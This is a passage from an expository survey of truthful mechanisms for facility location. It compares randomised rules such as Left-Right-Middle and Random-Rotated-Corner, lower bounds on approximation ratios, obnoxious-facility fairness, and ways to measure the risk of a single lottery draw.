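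If the map were first turned by 45 degrees, the same four people would live at the corners of the rectangle, and each would expect to travel about 1.207. Random-Rotated-Corner therefore turns the map through a random angle before it draws the rectangle. The rule remains truthful because people have no control over the angle. Its ratio for the largest expected cost is just under 1.598, and the worst case is a large number of people evenly spaced around a circle.

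The individual draws leave someone farther from the facility than a dictator would. With people at the compass points, Random-Corner always leaves two of them √5 from the facility, about 2.24 times the optimum. With people all around the circle, someone is directly opposite the chosen corner, at a distance of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is true of every draw under both corner rules, whereas a dictator never leaves anyone more than 2 away.

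### How low the ratios can go in the plane

Barak and Talgam-Cohen also prove that every rule that is truthful in expectation has a ratio of at least 1.605 for the expected realised cost in the plane. This is slightly higher than the 1.598 that Random-Rotated-Corner achieves for the largest expected cost, so the two costs are not equally hard to keep low. Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon (2026), in *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces*, found the same lower bound independently. The proof moves people around in three stages and uses truthfulness to limit how the facility can respond:

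1. Half the people live at a point O and half at a point A, one unit apart. The expected distances from O and A to the facility add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. Suppose that it is O's.
2. Everyone at O moves to two new points that form an equilateral triangle with A, centred on O. The expected distance from O to the facility cannot fall. If it did, people who really lived at O would gain by reporting the new points. A facility that is 0.5 from the centre is on average at least 1.049 from the triangle's corners, so at least one corner has an expected distance of 1.049 or more.
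3. The people at this corner spread out evenly around a circle centred on it, with a radius of √3, which is the length of the triangle's sides. The expected distance from the corner to the facility is still at least 1.049, for the same reason.

The best location is now the centre of the circle, where the longest trip is √3. Wherever the facility goes, somebody lives almost directly opposite, at a distance of about √3 plus the facility's distance from the centre. If there are enough people to fill the circle, the expected realised cost is therefore at least √3 + 1.049, which is 1.605 times the optimum.

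The same arrangement shows why the largest expected cost is easier to keep low. It is one person's average cost over all the draws, and nobody lives opposite the facility in every draw. By averaging over the people around the circle, Barak and Talgam-Cohen find that at least one of them must have an expected distance of 1.09 times the optimum. The lowest achievable ratio for this cost is between 1.09 and 1.598.

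For the expected realised cost, the lower bound on the approximation ratio is 1.605 and the upper bound is nearly 2. The Centroid Mechanism builds at the average location with probability 1/2 and at a random resident's home otherwise, which gives a ratio of 2 − 1/n. Nguyễn and colleagues use a different centre and reach 2 − (3 − √2)/(n + 2). For ten people, the ratios are 1.9 and about 1.87, and both approach 2 as the population grows.

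### Two people and the space beside the road

The rule with the lowest possible ratio on a line is not the best rule for two people in the plane, because in the plane one can also build off the line between their homes. Suppose that two people live one kilometre apart in open country, one due east of the other. A coin toss decides whether to build half a kilometre north or half a kilometre south of the midpoint between them. Both people travel 1/√2 km, or about 0.71 km, whichever way the coin falls.

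With this rule, the largest expected cost, the expected realised cost and the cost in each draw all equal √2 times the optimum. This is better than the 3/2 possible for the expected realised cost when everything has to stay on the line, even though the best location is on the line. Someone who exaggerates their position pulls the midpoint closer but pushes the facility farther out to the side. The rule is truthful only in expectation. If the people live at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the second knows that the facility will be to the north, they can report (1, −1) and have it built at their home.

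Three groups found this rule in 2026. One of them, Gomes, Klumper and colleagues, also showed in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* that it doesn't extend to larger groups in the obvious way. If the town picks two residents at random and applies the rule to them, the ratio approaches 2 when almost everyone lives in one place.

If everyone lives along one road but the facility can stand beside it, like a radio antenna, there is no need for a lottery at all. Gomes and colleagues and Nguyễn and colleagues both propose building to one side of the midpoint, at a distance equal to half the gap between the outermost homes. On the ten-person road, this is the point (0.5, 0.5), and everyone travels about 0.71. The squared distance from a person at x to this facility is

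½(x − L)² + ½(x − R)²,

which is also the average of the squared distances under Left-Right. No lie can bring either end closer, so the rule is truthful for any number of people. It replaces an even chance of travelling 0 or 1 with a certain 0.71. However, many of the choices that this model describes, such as a tax rate or a room temperature, have no space beside the scale.

### Many dimensions

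A location can also represent a position on several issues, with one dimension for each. For both costs, the advantage of lotteries shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, and the corner rules fail after only a few. If there is a person at distance 1 from the centre in each direction along every axis, choosing a random corner of the surrounding box gives each person an expected distance of about 1.93 in three dimensions and 2.19 in four, where the rule is already worse than dictatorship.

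Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that no other truthful rule can escape this problem. They start with a crowd at a single point and repeat one step:

- Take the crowd at the current point and move its members one unit away, in directions that are spread evenly over a set of dimensions not used so far.
- As before, truthfulness prevents the facility from getting closer, in expectation, to the point that the crowd has just left.
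- If the facility is at distance r from that point, most of the new directions are nearly at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, its average distance from the new points is therefore about √(r² + 1).
- At least one of the new points has an expected distance at least as large as this average. The crowd there becomes the starting point for the next step.

After k steps, some people expect to travel about √k. The chosen points follow the edges of a k-dimensional cube from one corner to the opposite one, and every corner is √k/2 from the centre. The people left behind along the way are about as close to the centre, so building there would make the longest trip about √k/2, half of what some people expect to travel under the rule. This gives a lower bound on the largest expected cost, and the same bound applies to the expected largest cost, which is at least as large by Jensen's inequality.

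The ratio is at least 2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the bound approaches 2 slowly. The formulas in the proof give a lower bound of about 1.31 for 100 dimensions and 1.92 for 10,000, and the construction for 100 dimensions uses 11¹⁰ people, or about 26 billion. The result rules out a lottery that beats dictatorship by a fixed margin for every number of dimensions and people, but it has little bearing on a committee of ten that must settle three issues.

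Some other proofs from 2026 reach higher bounds, though only for the expected realised cost. Gomes and colleagues start with people at the corners of a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and then spread one group around it. They also show that in the plane the ratio is at least 1.277 with three or more people and just above 1.5 with fifteen. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, use steps of varying length instead of equal ones, which makes their bound approach 2 much faster.

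| Paper (2026) | Lower bound in the plane | Lower bound as dimensions increase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues, July | 1.577 | Approaches 1.707 | Expected realised |
| Hastings and Ivkov, August | No specific figure | Approaches 2 | Expected realised |
| Barak and Talgam-Cohen, August | 1.605 | Approaches 2 | Expected realised |
| Barak and Talgam-Cohen, August | 1.09 | Approaches 2 | Largest expected |
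| Nguyễn and colleagues, September | 1.605 | Approaches 2 | Expected realised |

All the figures in the table are for large populations. Before these papers, the best lower bound in the plane was 1.118.

### Should a town judge a lottery by expected costs?

Barak and Talgam-Cohen argue for the largest expected cost on grounds of consistency. Truthfulness in expectation already assumes that people judge their own prospects by expected distance, so it is natural to judge the rule the same way. A low largest expected cost then means that the rule gives nobody a bad prospect by their own standard.

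Left-Right and the corner rules do not need the assumption to be truthful. They are truthful for every random draw, so people would report honestly however much they disliked risk. The assumption affects only the ratio. If hardship grows with the square of the distance, Left-Right gives everyone on the ten-person road an expected hardship of 0.5, while the midpoint gives them 0.25, so the ratio is 2 instead of 1.

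The argument also moves from how people behave to what the town should aim for, and these can differ. A council might predict people's reports well by assuming they minimise expected distance, and still not want to build a library that four or six of its ten residents must cross the whole town to reach.

Expected costs are easier to defend if the town draws lots repeatedly. If a coin toss decides each month which end of the road a mobile library parks at, each resident's average trip over several years will probably be close to 0.5, so the largest expected cost describes people's experience well. If the town builds one library that will stand for fifty years, some people on the ten-person road will always travel 0 and the rest will always travel 1, and nobody will travel 0.5.

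The expected realised cost reflects the outcome of each draw better than the largest expected cost does, because it averages the longest trip in each draw. For Left-Right it equals the realised cost exactly, since the longest trip is the same whichever way the coin falls. In general, though, a good draw can offset a bad one in the average. Barak and Talgam-Cohen study a rule that turns the axes at random and takes the median along each one. Its ratio for the expected realised cost is 2 in any number of dimensions. Without the random turn, the ratio can come close to 2.41 when there are many dimensions, so an unlucky turn can produce a worse result than the guarantee suggests.

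The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two rules. Judged by the largest expected cost, Random-Rotated-Corner does better than dictatorship in the plane, with a ratio of 1.598 against 2. But in a single draw, it can leave somebody 2.41 times as far from the facility as necessary, which a dictatorship never does. A dictatorship, however, gives people who live far from the dictator no chance of a better result.

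## Why truthful rules keep landing on the ends

Random Rank builds at one group's home on every draw, partly because it is universally truthful. A rule that only has to be truthful in expectation can build between two groups on some draws, but for some populations only about half the time. The limit arises because a resident can bring the facility closer by exaggerating their position whenever the draw lands in the middle. A rule can discourage this only by sometimes building at the exaggerated position itself.

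### The Left-Right-Middle rule

Later papers call Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery Left-Right-Middle. It picks each of the two ends with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. The lie from 0.6 to 0.8 in the earlier example neither gained nor lost anything, and in general the rule is truthful because the expected loss from a lie is at least as large as the expected gain. If a resident claims to live a distance d beyond the rightmost home, the rightmost report moves d farther from them, for an expected loss of d/4. The midpoint moves at most d/2 closer, for an expected gain of at most d/4.

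The lie therefore never helps. Understating doesn't help either, because only the person at an outermost home can pull that end inwards, and doing so moves both the end and the midpoint away from them.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz also proved that no group of residents can lie together in a way that benefits all of them. The least obvious case is when the two outermost residents agree to report positions closer to the middle. Every possible location still lies between their homes, so their expected distances still add up to the distance between those homes, and one can gain only if the other loses.

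The probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 put the least probability on the ends that still keeps the rule truthful. If the rule builds at each end with probability q and at the midpoint with probability 1 − 2q, the liar loses qd and gains up to (1 − 2q)d/2. The loss is at least as large as the gain only if q is at least 1/4, so the two ends together must receive at least half of the probability. The ratio for the expected realised cost is 1 + 2q, which rises from 3/2 when q is 1/4 to 2 under the Left-Right rule, where q is 1/2.

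### Limits on the maximum cost

No truthful rule can achieve a ratio below 2 if it is deterministic, or below 3/2 if it is randomised. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove both bounds using only two people. For deterministic rules, suppose the two live at 0 and 1 and the rule builds at 0.6. (If it builds to the left of the middle, the same argument works in mirror image.) Now suppose the second person really lives at 0.6. The best location is then 0.3, where the longest trip is 0.3, so a ratio below 2 requires building strictly between the two homes. But then the second person can claim to live at 1 and get the facility built at their own home.

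The proof for lotteries also starts with people at 0 and 1. Their expected distances from the facility add up to at least 1, so one of them, say the person at 1, expects to travel at least 0.5. If this person moves to 2, the facility's expected distance from the point 1 must still be at least 0.5, because otherwise someone who really lived at 1 would claim to live at 2. The midpoint is now 1, so the longest trip is 1 plus the facility's distance from that point. The longest trip therefore averages at least 1.5, but it would be 1 if the facility were always at the midpoint.

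Phantom rules show why universally truthful lotteries do not achieve a ratio below 2. With two people and an efficient rule, each draw has one phantom, and the facility goes between the two homes only if the phantom is there. If the road is divided into 100 equal stretches, at least one of them contains the phantom with probability 1% or less. When the two people live at the ends of that stretch, the facility goes to one of their homes at least 99% of the time, and the ratio is at least 1.99. Shorter stretches bring the ratio as close to 2 as desired. The result in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* also covers rules without phantoms, provided the lottery is over a countable list of rules.

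*Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) studies a line on which one facility already stands. It finds the same lower bounds for the maximum cost as when there is only one facility, 2 for deterministic mechanisms and essentially 1.5 for randomised ones.

These results depend on measuring a rule by a ratio, which treats a doubled trip as equally bad on a short stretch and a long one. *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors* (2017) instead measures how much longer the longest trip is than it needs to be, on a road that runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, this excess is at least 1/4 for any deterministic truthful rule and at least 1/6 for any truthful lottery. Putting every phantom at 0.5 achieves 1/4, and using that rule with probability 1/3 and Left-Right-Middle with probability 2/3 achieves 1/6.

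On the ten-person road, this mixture builds at 0.5 two-thirds of the time and at an end one-third of the time. It can be less extreme than Left-Right-Middle there because it uses the length of the road, but it is more extreme when people live close together.

### The average or a random rank

The outcome of Left-Right-Middle does not depend on the sizes of the groups. On the ten-person road, it gives everyone an expected distance of 0.5 whether the split is six to four or nine to one. Aziz and colleagues propose a mechanism that takes group sizes into account, using the average with probability p and Random Rank otherwise. It is strongly proportional in expectation for any p because both of its parts are.

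The rule is truthful in expectation exactly when p is at most 1/2. Suppose that one of n people exaggerates their position by d, away from the average:

- The average moves d/n towards their true home. This happens with probability p, so the expected gain is at most pd/n.
- Random Rank picks their own report with probability 1/n, and the facility is then d away from their home when it would have been next door. The expected loss is (1 − p)d/n.

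Nothing else changes, so lying cannot help if 1 − p ≥ p, which means p is at most 1/2. If p is above 1/2, anyone who does not live at the average gains from a small exaggeration. The number of people cancels out, so this limit is the same for groups of any size.

On the ten-person road with p = 1/2, the rule builds at 0.4 with probability 0.5, at 0 with probability 0.3 and at 1 with probability 0.2.

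| Rule | Where it builds | Expected distance from 0 and from 1 | Average longest trip | Chance that somebody travels the whole road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Rank | 0 (60%), 1 (40%) | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 | 100% |
| Average or Random Rank | 0 (30%), 0.4 (50%), 1 (20%) | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Left-Right | 0 (50%), 1 (50%) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Left-Right-Middle | 0 (25%), 0.5 (50%), 1 (25%) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% |

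Including the average leaves both groups' expected distances unchanged, but the facility now goes to that compromise location half the time. In the three-person example, with two people at 0 and one at 1/3, the facility goes to 1/9 with probability 1/2, to 0 with probability 1/3 and to 1/3 with probability 1/6.

The improvement makes the rule somewhat less robust. Somebody who knew the town would use the average would exaggerate, so the rule is not universally truthful. Like Left-Right-Middle, it also fails if people dislike risk. If hardship grows with the square of the distance, a small lie of size d adds only d² to the liar's hardship when Random Rank picks their report, while the gain from moving the average is roughly proportional to d. For any p above 0, a small enough lie then benefits the liar, so only plain Random Rank remains truthful.

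### An earlier version for squared distances

Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, had already studied the p = 1/2 version, with a random person's home in place of a random rank. This is also the Centroid Mechanism on a line. Their concern was total welfare, which they measured by the sum of everyone's squared distances. People in their model still judge their own prospects by plain expected distance, so the rule is truthful in their sense.

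The average location minimises the sum of squared distances. Building at a random person's home gives exactly twice that minimum in expectation, wherever people live. This is because the sum at any point y equals the minimum plus n times the squared distance from y to the average, and this extra term, averaged over all the homes, equals the minimum. On the ten-person road, the sum is 2.4 at the average, 0.4, while a random home gives 4 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, or 4.8 in expectation. Using each rule with probability one half gives 3.6 in expectation, which is 1.5 times the minimum.

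Feldman and Wilf proved that no truthful lottery has a worst-case ratio below 1.5, and that no truthful deterministic rule has one below 2, the ratio the median achieves. The limits are the same for the maximum cost, although the best locations and the best rules differ.

Their paper also explains why a probability of one half keeps appearing. They call a deterministic rule a boomerang if a lie can only move the facility directly away from the liar, as when the rule builds at the report with a fixed rank. A rule that runs any lottery over boomerang rules with probability one half, and otherwise builds at the lottery's average location, is truthful in expectation. If a lie moves the lottery's possible locations away from the liar by m on average, the liar loses m/2 from the lottery. The average location moves by at most m, so the liar gains at most m/2 from it.

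This recipe turns Left-Right into Left-Right-Middle, and Random Rank into the average-or-Random-Rank rule. According to Feldman and Wilf, it covered every truthful rule that researchers had recently proposed for placing one facility on a line, but they also found a truthful lottery that it does not cover.

### Why the ends get at least half

The recipe shows that a rule can be truthful if it puts half of its probability on the original lottery, but not that it must do this to be truthful. There is a short argument that it must if the rule treats short and long roads alike, as Random Rank and Left-Right-Middle do.

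Suppose that two people live at different points, and that the facility lands a fraction Z of the way from the left home to the right one. Z is random and always between 0 and 1, and its distribution does not depend on where the two homes are. Now the person on the right exaggerates by a small distance d. If Z is 1, the facility follows the report and ends up d away from their home. If Z is less than 1, the facility moves Zd closer. For the lie not to pay, the probability that Z is 1 must be at least as large as the contribution of the other draws to the average of Z. Adding the probability that Z is 1 to both sides gives

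P(Z = 1) ≥ E[Z] / 2.

The same argument for the person on the left gives

P(Z = 0) ≥ (1 − E[Z]) / 2.

Together, the two homes receive a probability of at least 1/2, whatever the average location is.

The bounds also hold for groups of neighbours, because if they adopt the lie one after another, truthfulness implies that no step can bring the facility closer to their real home in expectation. On the ten-person road, a rule that is proportional in expectation has an average location of 0.4. If it also treats short and long roads alike, it must place the facility at 1 with probability at least 0.2 and at 0 with probability at least 0.3. The average-or-Random-Rank rule with p = 1/2 has exactly these probabilities, so no rule of this kind can put less probability on the ends of this road.

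A town can avoid this argument by treating some pairs of homes differently from others, but Procaccia, Wajc and Zhang (2018) proved a lemma in *Approximation-Variance Tradeoffs in Facility Location Games* that limits this option. The lemma covers rules that are truthful in expectation on a line without ends, where people care only about expected distance. It is about two people, but it extends to larger populations if several people live at each home.

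Between the two homes, each home has a margin next to it whose width is a chosen fraction of the gap between them. A rule's leakage is the contribution of draws in the margins or beyond the homes to the facility's expected distance from the midpoint, divided by half the gap. A draw exactly on a home adds its full probability to the leakage, a draw in the central region adds nothing, and a draw beyond the homes adds more than its probability. By the lemma, for any margins, however narrow, and any number below 1/2, there is a pair of homes for which the leakage exceeds that number.

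If the rule always builds between the reported homes, each draw adds at most its probability to the leakage. For some pair of homes, the facility must therefore land next to one of them with probability close to 1/2 or more. A rule that sometimes builds outside the two homes might land next to them less often, but the results are worse. For example, a rule that always builds at 0.5 is truthful because it ignores the reports, and it never lands on an end of the ten-person road. But if two people live at 3 and 4, the facility is 3 away from their midpoint, and the leakage is 6.

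The 3/2 bound on its own would allow the milder pattern of always building a quarter of the way in from one home or the other, because it only requires the facility's average distance from the midpoint to be a quarter of the gap for some pair of homes. The lemma shows that no truthful rule can keep to such a pattern everywhere. Feldman and Wilf use a related idea in their lower bound for squared distances. They suppose that a truthful rule has a ratio below 1.5 and find two homes 4 apart, say at 0 and 4, for which the facility's expected distances from 1 and 3 add up to nearly 3 or more. The two distances add up to 2 anywhere between those points and to 4 at either home, so the facility must often be in the outer quarters.

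The lemma does not identify the pair of homes that a rule will often land on. The mixture of Left-Right-Middle and phantoms at 0.5 lands on an end of the ten-person road only a third of the time. But if everybody lives at 0 or 0.1, all the phantoms are to their right, so the phantom rule always builds at 0.1 and the mixture lands on one of the two homes two-thirds of the time. A town that knows its residents live far apart might still accept the mixture. Procaccia and colleagues needed the lemma to find the best trade-off between the mean and standard deviation of a rule's maximum cost.

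### A facility that nobody wants nearby

People want to be as far as possible from a waste site, a prison or a power plant, so each person's benefit is their distance from the site, and the worst place for it is their own home. Truthful rules that don't use chance are therefore much more restricted than they are for libraries.

Feigenbaum and Sethuraman (2014), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location Models*, proved that for any given number of people, a truthful deterministic rule can choose between at most two locations. Their argument first considers one resident while everyone else's reports stay fixed. The resident wants the facility as far away as possible, and the farthest location they can bring about is always either the leftmost or the rightmost. A truthful rule therefore gives the resident at most two locations to choose between,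 and the choice depends only on which side of their midpoint the resident lives.

A resident can therefore always move their report to one end of the road or the other without changing the result. Every result that the rule can produce must then also occur when all the reports are at the ends. There are only finitely many such cases, so the rule can choose only finitely many locations. Ibara and Nagamochi had already shown that a truthful rule with finitely many possible locations has at most two. The rule can switch from the right-hand site to the left-hand one only if somebody crosses the midpoint from left to right.

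The standard example uses the ends of the road as the two sites, though they can be elsewhere. The rule builds at 1 if at least half of the people live in the left half of the road, and at 0 otherwise. On the ten-person road, it puts the waste site next to the four people at 1, with certainty.

For total distance, this rule has a ratio of 3, and Feigenbaum and Sethuraman proved that no truthful deterministic rule does better. If five people live just to the left of 0.5 and five live at 1, the rule builds at 1. The first five get about 0.5 each and the others get nothing, for a total of about 2.5, whereas building at 0 would give a total of about 7.5. For the distance of the person closest to the site, no finite ratio is possible, because people may live at both candidate locations.

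Lotteries help, but how much depends on when one measures the worst-off person's distance.

| What the town wants to maximise | Best ratio without chance | Ratios for truthful lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 3 | 1.5 is achievable, and none is below 1.155 |
| Smallest distance in each draw, averaged over draws | None is finite | None is below 1.5 |
| Smallest expected distance | None is finite | 1 is achievable |

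The 1.5 for total distance comes from a lottery by Cheng, Yu and Zhang, and the 1.155 (exactly 2/√3) comes from Feigenbaum and Sethuraman. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman also studied a mixed case, such as a transit station that some residents want nearby and others want far away. Their lottery for this case has a ratio of 23/13, or about 1.77, and it builds at one of the two ends with probability 20/23.

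The 1.5 in the second row comes from a long street with an empty stretch near each end and closely spaced homes in between. The only good places for the site are the two empty stretches, and a lottery with a ratio below 1.5 must use them more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose it uses the left one at least as often as the right one. If the people living at the left end spread out and fill the empty stretch next to them, the lottery must put the site at the other end of the street more than two-thirds of the time. This raises the site's expected distance from the left end, so the people living there would gain by falsely reporting that they are spread out.

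### Fair shares of distance

*Proportional Fairness in Obnoxious Facility Location* (Lam, Aziz and colleagues, 2023) adapts proportionality to this setting. Its main condition requires the site to be at least |S|/(2n) from any group of |S| people at the same point. On the ten-person road, the site must be at least 0.3 from the six people at 0 and 0.2 from the four at 1, so any location from 0.3 to 0.8 is fair. A fair location always exists because the forbidden zones around the groups have a total length of at most 1, so at least a boundary point is free. If the required distance were doubled, the condition could not always be met, because if everybody lived at 0.5, the site would have to be a full road's length away from them.

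No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee every resident even a small fixed distance from the chosen site, because a resident may live at one of the two candidate sites. A universally truthful lottery has the same problem on individual draws, because each rule it can select has its own one or two candidate sites.

A town might use a fair deterministic rule anyway and accept some lying. Lam and colleagues show how badly this can go for the rule that maximises total distance while keeping the site at least 1/(2n) from everybody. Suppose ten people all live just short of 0.05 and all claim to live at 1. The rule then builds at 0, about 0.05 from all of them. If one of them reported honestly, the site would move only to just short of 0.1, which is hardly farther from their homes. If all ten were honest, it would go to 1, about 19 times as far from their homes as 0 is.

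Lotteries that are truthful in expectation avoid this problem, and the two that Lam and colleagues recommend build only at the ends of the road. In the lottery by Cheng, Yu and Zhang, the probabilities depend on how many people live in each half. On the ten-person road, it builds at 0 with probability 0.43 and at 1 with probability 0.57. The people at 0 then have an expected distance of 0.57 and the people at 1 have an expected distance of 0.43, both well above the fair shares. The other lottery is equally likely to build at either end, unless everybody lives in the same half, in which case it builds at the end in the other half. This guarantees everyone an expected distance of at least 0.5.

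Here the preference for the ends does not come only from truthfulness. Lam and colleagues prove that if a fair lottery ever builds in the interior, there is another fair lottery that uses only the two ends and gives every person at least as much expected distance. To see why, replace a site at y with a lottery that builds at 1 with probability y and at 0 otherwise. Somebody who lives at x is then

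x + y − 2xy

away on average, which is never less than their original distance from y. With a library, a more spread-out lottery makes people in the middle worse off. With a waste site it makes them better off, and people at the ends are indifferent. A town that judges lotteries by expected distance therefore has no reason to avoid the ends even if it already knows where everyone lives.

Under the coin toss, a resident at 1 expects to be 0.5 from the waste site, but half the time it is next door and they get none of the distance that the fair share was meant to secure. On the ten-person road, every draw does this to either four people or six. Always building at 0.5 would also be truthful and would keep the site 0.5 away from all ten, but it would be the worst possible choice for anyone who lived in the middle.

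## Measuring the risk of a single draw

A council that will draw lots only once needs to know how bad the result of that draw can be. Researchers judge lotteries by at least four standards. The Left-Right-Middle rule is perfect by one of these standards, but by another it is no better than building at the home of one resident chosen in advance.

### Four standards

For each draw, divide the longest trip anyone makes to the library by the longest trip they would make to the best location. Call this the realised ratio, X. On a line, X is 1 if the library is at the midpoint between the outermost homes, and it rises steadily to 2 as the library moves to either of those homes. From weakest to strongest, the standards are:

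- Expected cost before the draw: the largest expected cost is at most r times the lowest possible.
- Expected realised cost: the average of X over the draws is at most r.
- A bound with a stated probability: X is at most r with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the town accepts.
- An every-draw guarantee: X is at most r whatever the draw.

A rule with an every-draw guarantee of r meets the other three standards with the same r. By the Jensen argument, a bound on the expected realised cost also bounds the expected cost before the draw. The two middle standards are less strictly ordered, since a rule can keep X below 1.2 nine times in ten and still average more than 1.2 because X is large the rest of the time. The probability standard becomes more demanding as δ shrinks, and at δ = 0 it is the same as the every-draw guarantee.

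Left-Right-Middle has a ratio of 1 for the expected cost before the draw and 1.5 for the expected realised cost. It builds at the midpoint half the time, so it achieves a ratio of 1 with probability 1/2. For any higher probability, the best ratio it can guarantee is 2, which holds for every draw.

### How averages and probabilities limit each other

*Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) compares the same standards for a different problem. For example, a food bank might receive crates one at a time and have to give each one immediately and permanently to one of n charities, without knowing what will arrive later. If it picks one charity at random and gives it everything, each charity has the same expected share, but every draw leaves all but one of them with nothing.

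Chen and Long give each final division a fairness score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it fully meets a chosen definition of fairness. They then link the average score to the chance of a good score. For any score S between 0 and 1 and any threshold α,

α × P(S ≥ α) ≤ E[S] ≤ α + (1 − α) × P(S > α).

The left side holds because draws that score at least α add at least α each to the average, and the other draws add at least zero. The right side holds because draws that score above α add at most 1 each, and the others add at most α. The average exactly equals the area under the curve of P(S ≥ z) from z = 0 to z = 1.

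The same bounds apply to the library if its score is 2 − X and the rule always builds between the outermost homes. The score is then 1 at the best location and 0 at an outermost home. Left-Right-Middle scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5.

Suppose a council knows only that a rule has an average ratio of 1.5. With α = 0, the right-hand bound shows that at least half of the draws give a trip less than twice as long as the best possible one. With α = 0.25, it shows that at least a third of them have a ratio below 1.75. The bound cannot guarantee any draws with a ratio below 1.5, because a rule that always built a quarter of the way in from one home or the other would have a ratio of exactly 1.5 on every draw. A lottery that is perfect half the time and terrible otherwise can have the same average.

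Converting a probability bound into a bound on the average loses less than converting in the other direction. If the ratio is at most 1.2 in at least 90% of draws, the average score is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the average ratio is at most 1.28.

### What drawing lots can improve

For the food bank, an every-draw guarantee is hopeless. One of Chen and Long's definitions of fairness asks whether each charity would reach 1/n of the total, by its own valuation, if it could add one crate that went elsewhere. They cite a proof that no rule without chance can guarantee every charity any fixed positive fraction of that share. They then prove that a lottery can't do so either, by turning any lottery into a rule without chance:

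1. When a crate arrives, list the charities to which the lottery might give it, given everything that has happened so far.
2. Give the crate to the lowest-numbered charity on the list.
3. Repeat for each crate. The lottery could have produced this exact sequence of choices, so the final division is one of its possible outcomes.

A deterministic rule can always choose an outcome that the lottery could have produced. If every possible outcome of the lottery is fair to some degree, then the rule's outcome is too. The rule needs no information about future crates because the lottery didn't use any. A deterministic rule can therefore match any fairness guarantee that a lottery offers for every draw.

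The argument does not extend to averages or probabilities, because a terrible outcome may be very unlikely. Chen and Long describe a lottery in which each charity keeps one of every k crates of similar value that it considers. As the number of charities grows, the probability that every charity reaches about 38% of the fair share (after adding one crate) approaches 1, and the average score is also at least about 38%. If the food bank instead draws a charity separately for each crate, the average score shrinks towards zero like 1/log n.

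Other definitions of fairness set tighter limits. One requires that no charity prefer another's crates once one well-chosen crate is removed from the other's pile. With n charities, no lottery can guarantee any positive degree of this with a probability above (n + 1)/(2n), which is 75% for two charities and 55% for ten. If the condition has to hold whichever crate is removed, the best average score a lottery can guarantee is zero.

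The food bank's conversion does not work for the library, because the library rule must also be truthful. The midpoint is always a possible outcome of Left-Right-Middle, but a rule that always picks it rewards lying. Each draw of a universally truthful rule selects a deterministic truthful rule and applies it to whatever people report. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic truthful rule has a ratio below 2 for every population, so the draws of a universally truthful rule cannot all have a ratio below 2 for every population either.

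A similar argument can also show that a lottery does no better on average. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) studies towns that can build only at certain sites. Suppose the sites are the whole numbers on a line, and one person lives just to the left of −1/2 and another just to the right of 1/2. The best site is 0, where each person travels slightly more than 1/2. But their nearest sites are −1 and 1, and if the town builds at one person's nearest site, the other travels slightly more than 1.5, about three times as far. The best ratio for deterministic truthful rules on a line is 3. By averaging over the deterministic rules a lottery might select, the paper shows that universally truthful lotteries cannot have a lower average ratio.

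When the town can build anywhere, the results so far give the following best ratios. They apply to a line without ends and to rules that never build outside the outermost reports.

| Standard | Universally truthful | Truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost before the draw | 1 | 1 |
| Expected realised cost | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bound that holds with probability 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bound that holds with any higher probability | 2 | 2 |
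| Every-draw guarantee | 2 | 2 |

The last two entries on the right follow from the leakage lemma, since for some pair of homes the library ends up next to one of them about half the time or more. No truthful rule of this kind can guarantee even a ratio of 1.99 with 51% probability. Left-Right-Middle does as well as possible on every line of the table, so a town that finds it too risky has to give up something, such as truthfulness or the requirement to work equally well on roads of any length.

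In the plane, lotteries that are truthful in expectation can give a better guarantee on every draw than deterministic truthful rules. Barak and Talgam-Cohen note that the bound of 2 for deterministic truthful rules also holds there, whereas the two-person coin toss beside the midpoint achieves √2 on every draw. This improvement is possible only because the coin toss is not universally truthful.

### Variance as a measure of risk

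A single draw is risky partly because its result is hard to predict, and variance is the usual measure of this unpredictability. Procaccia and colleagues borrow from finance the idea of weighing an average return against its variance. They ask how well a truthful rule can perform on average if its variance must stay below some limit. The question is trivial for total distance, which the median minimises without randomisation, so they study the longest trip.

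On the ten-person road, the longest trip under Left-Right-Middle averages 0.75, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.25. The town could reduce the standard deviation by mixing this rule with one that involves no chance, such as always building at the leftmost home. If it uses each rule half the time, the standard deviation falls only to about 0.22, and the average rises to 0.875.

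Their Generalised Left-Right-Middle family does better. It splits the midpoint into two points and moves them apart, each by a fraction α of the distance between the outermost homes. The rule then picks one of four points, the two outermost homes and the two inner points, each with probability 1/4. On the ten-person road:

| α | The four possible locations | Average longest trip | Standard deviation of the longest trip | Standard deviation of a trip from either end |
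|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1/4 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Every member of the family is truthful in expectation, for the same reason as the original. If the person at the right end exaggerates by d, the rightmost point moves d away from them, and the two inner points move towards them by d/2 − αd and d/2 + αd, which add up to d. All four points are equally likely, so the gain and the loss cancel. The expected distance from either end is 0.5 for every α, so the members of the family cannot be distinguished by expected distance before the draw.

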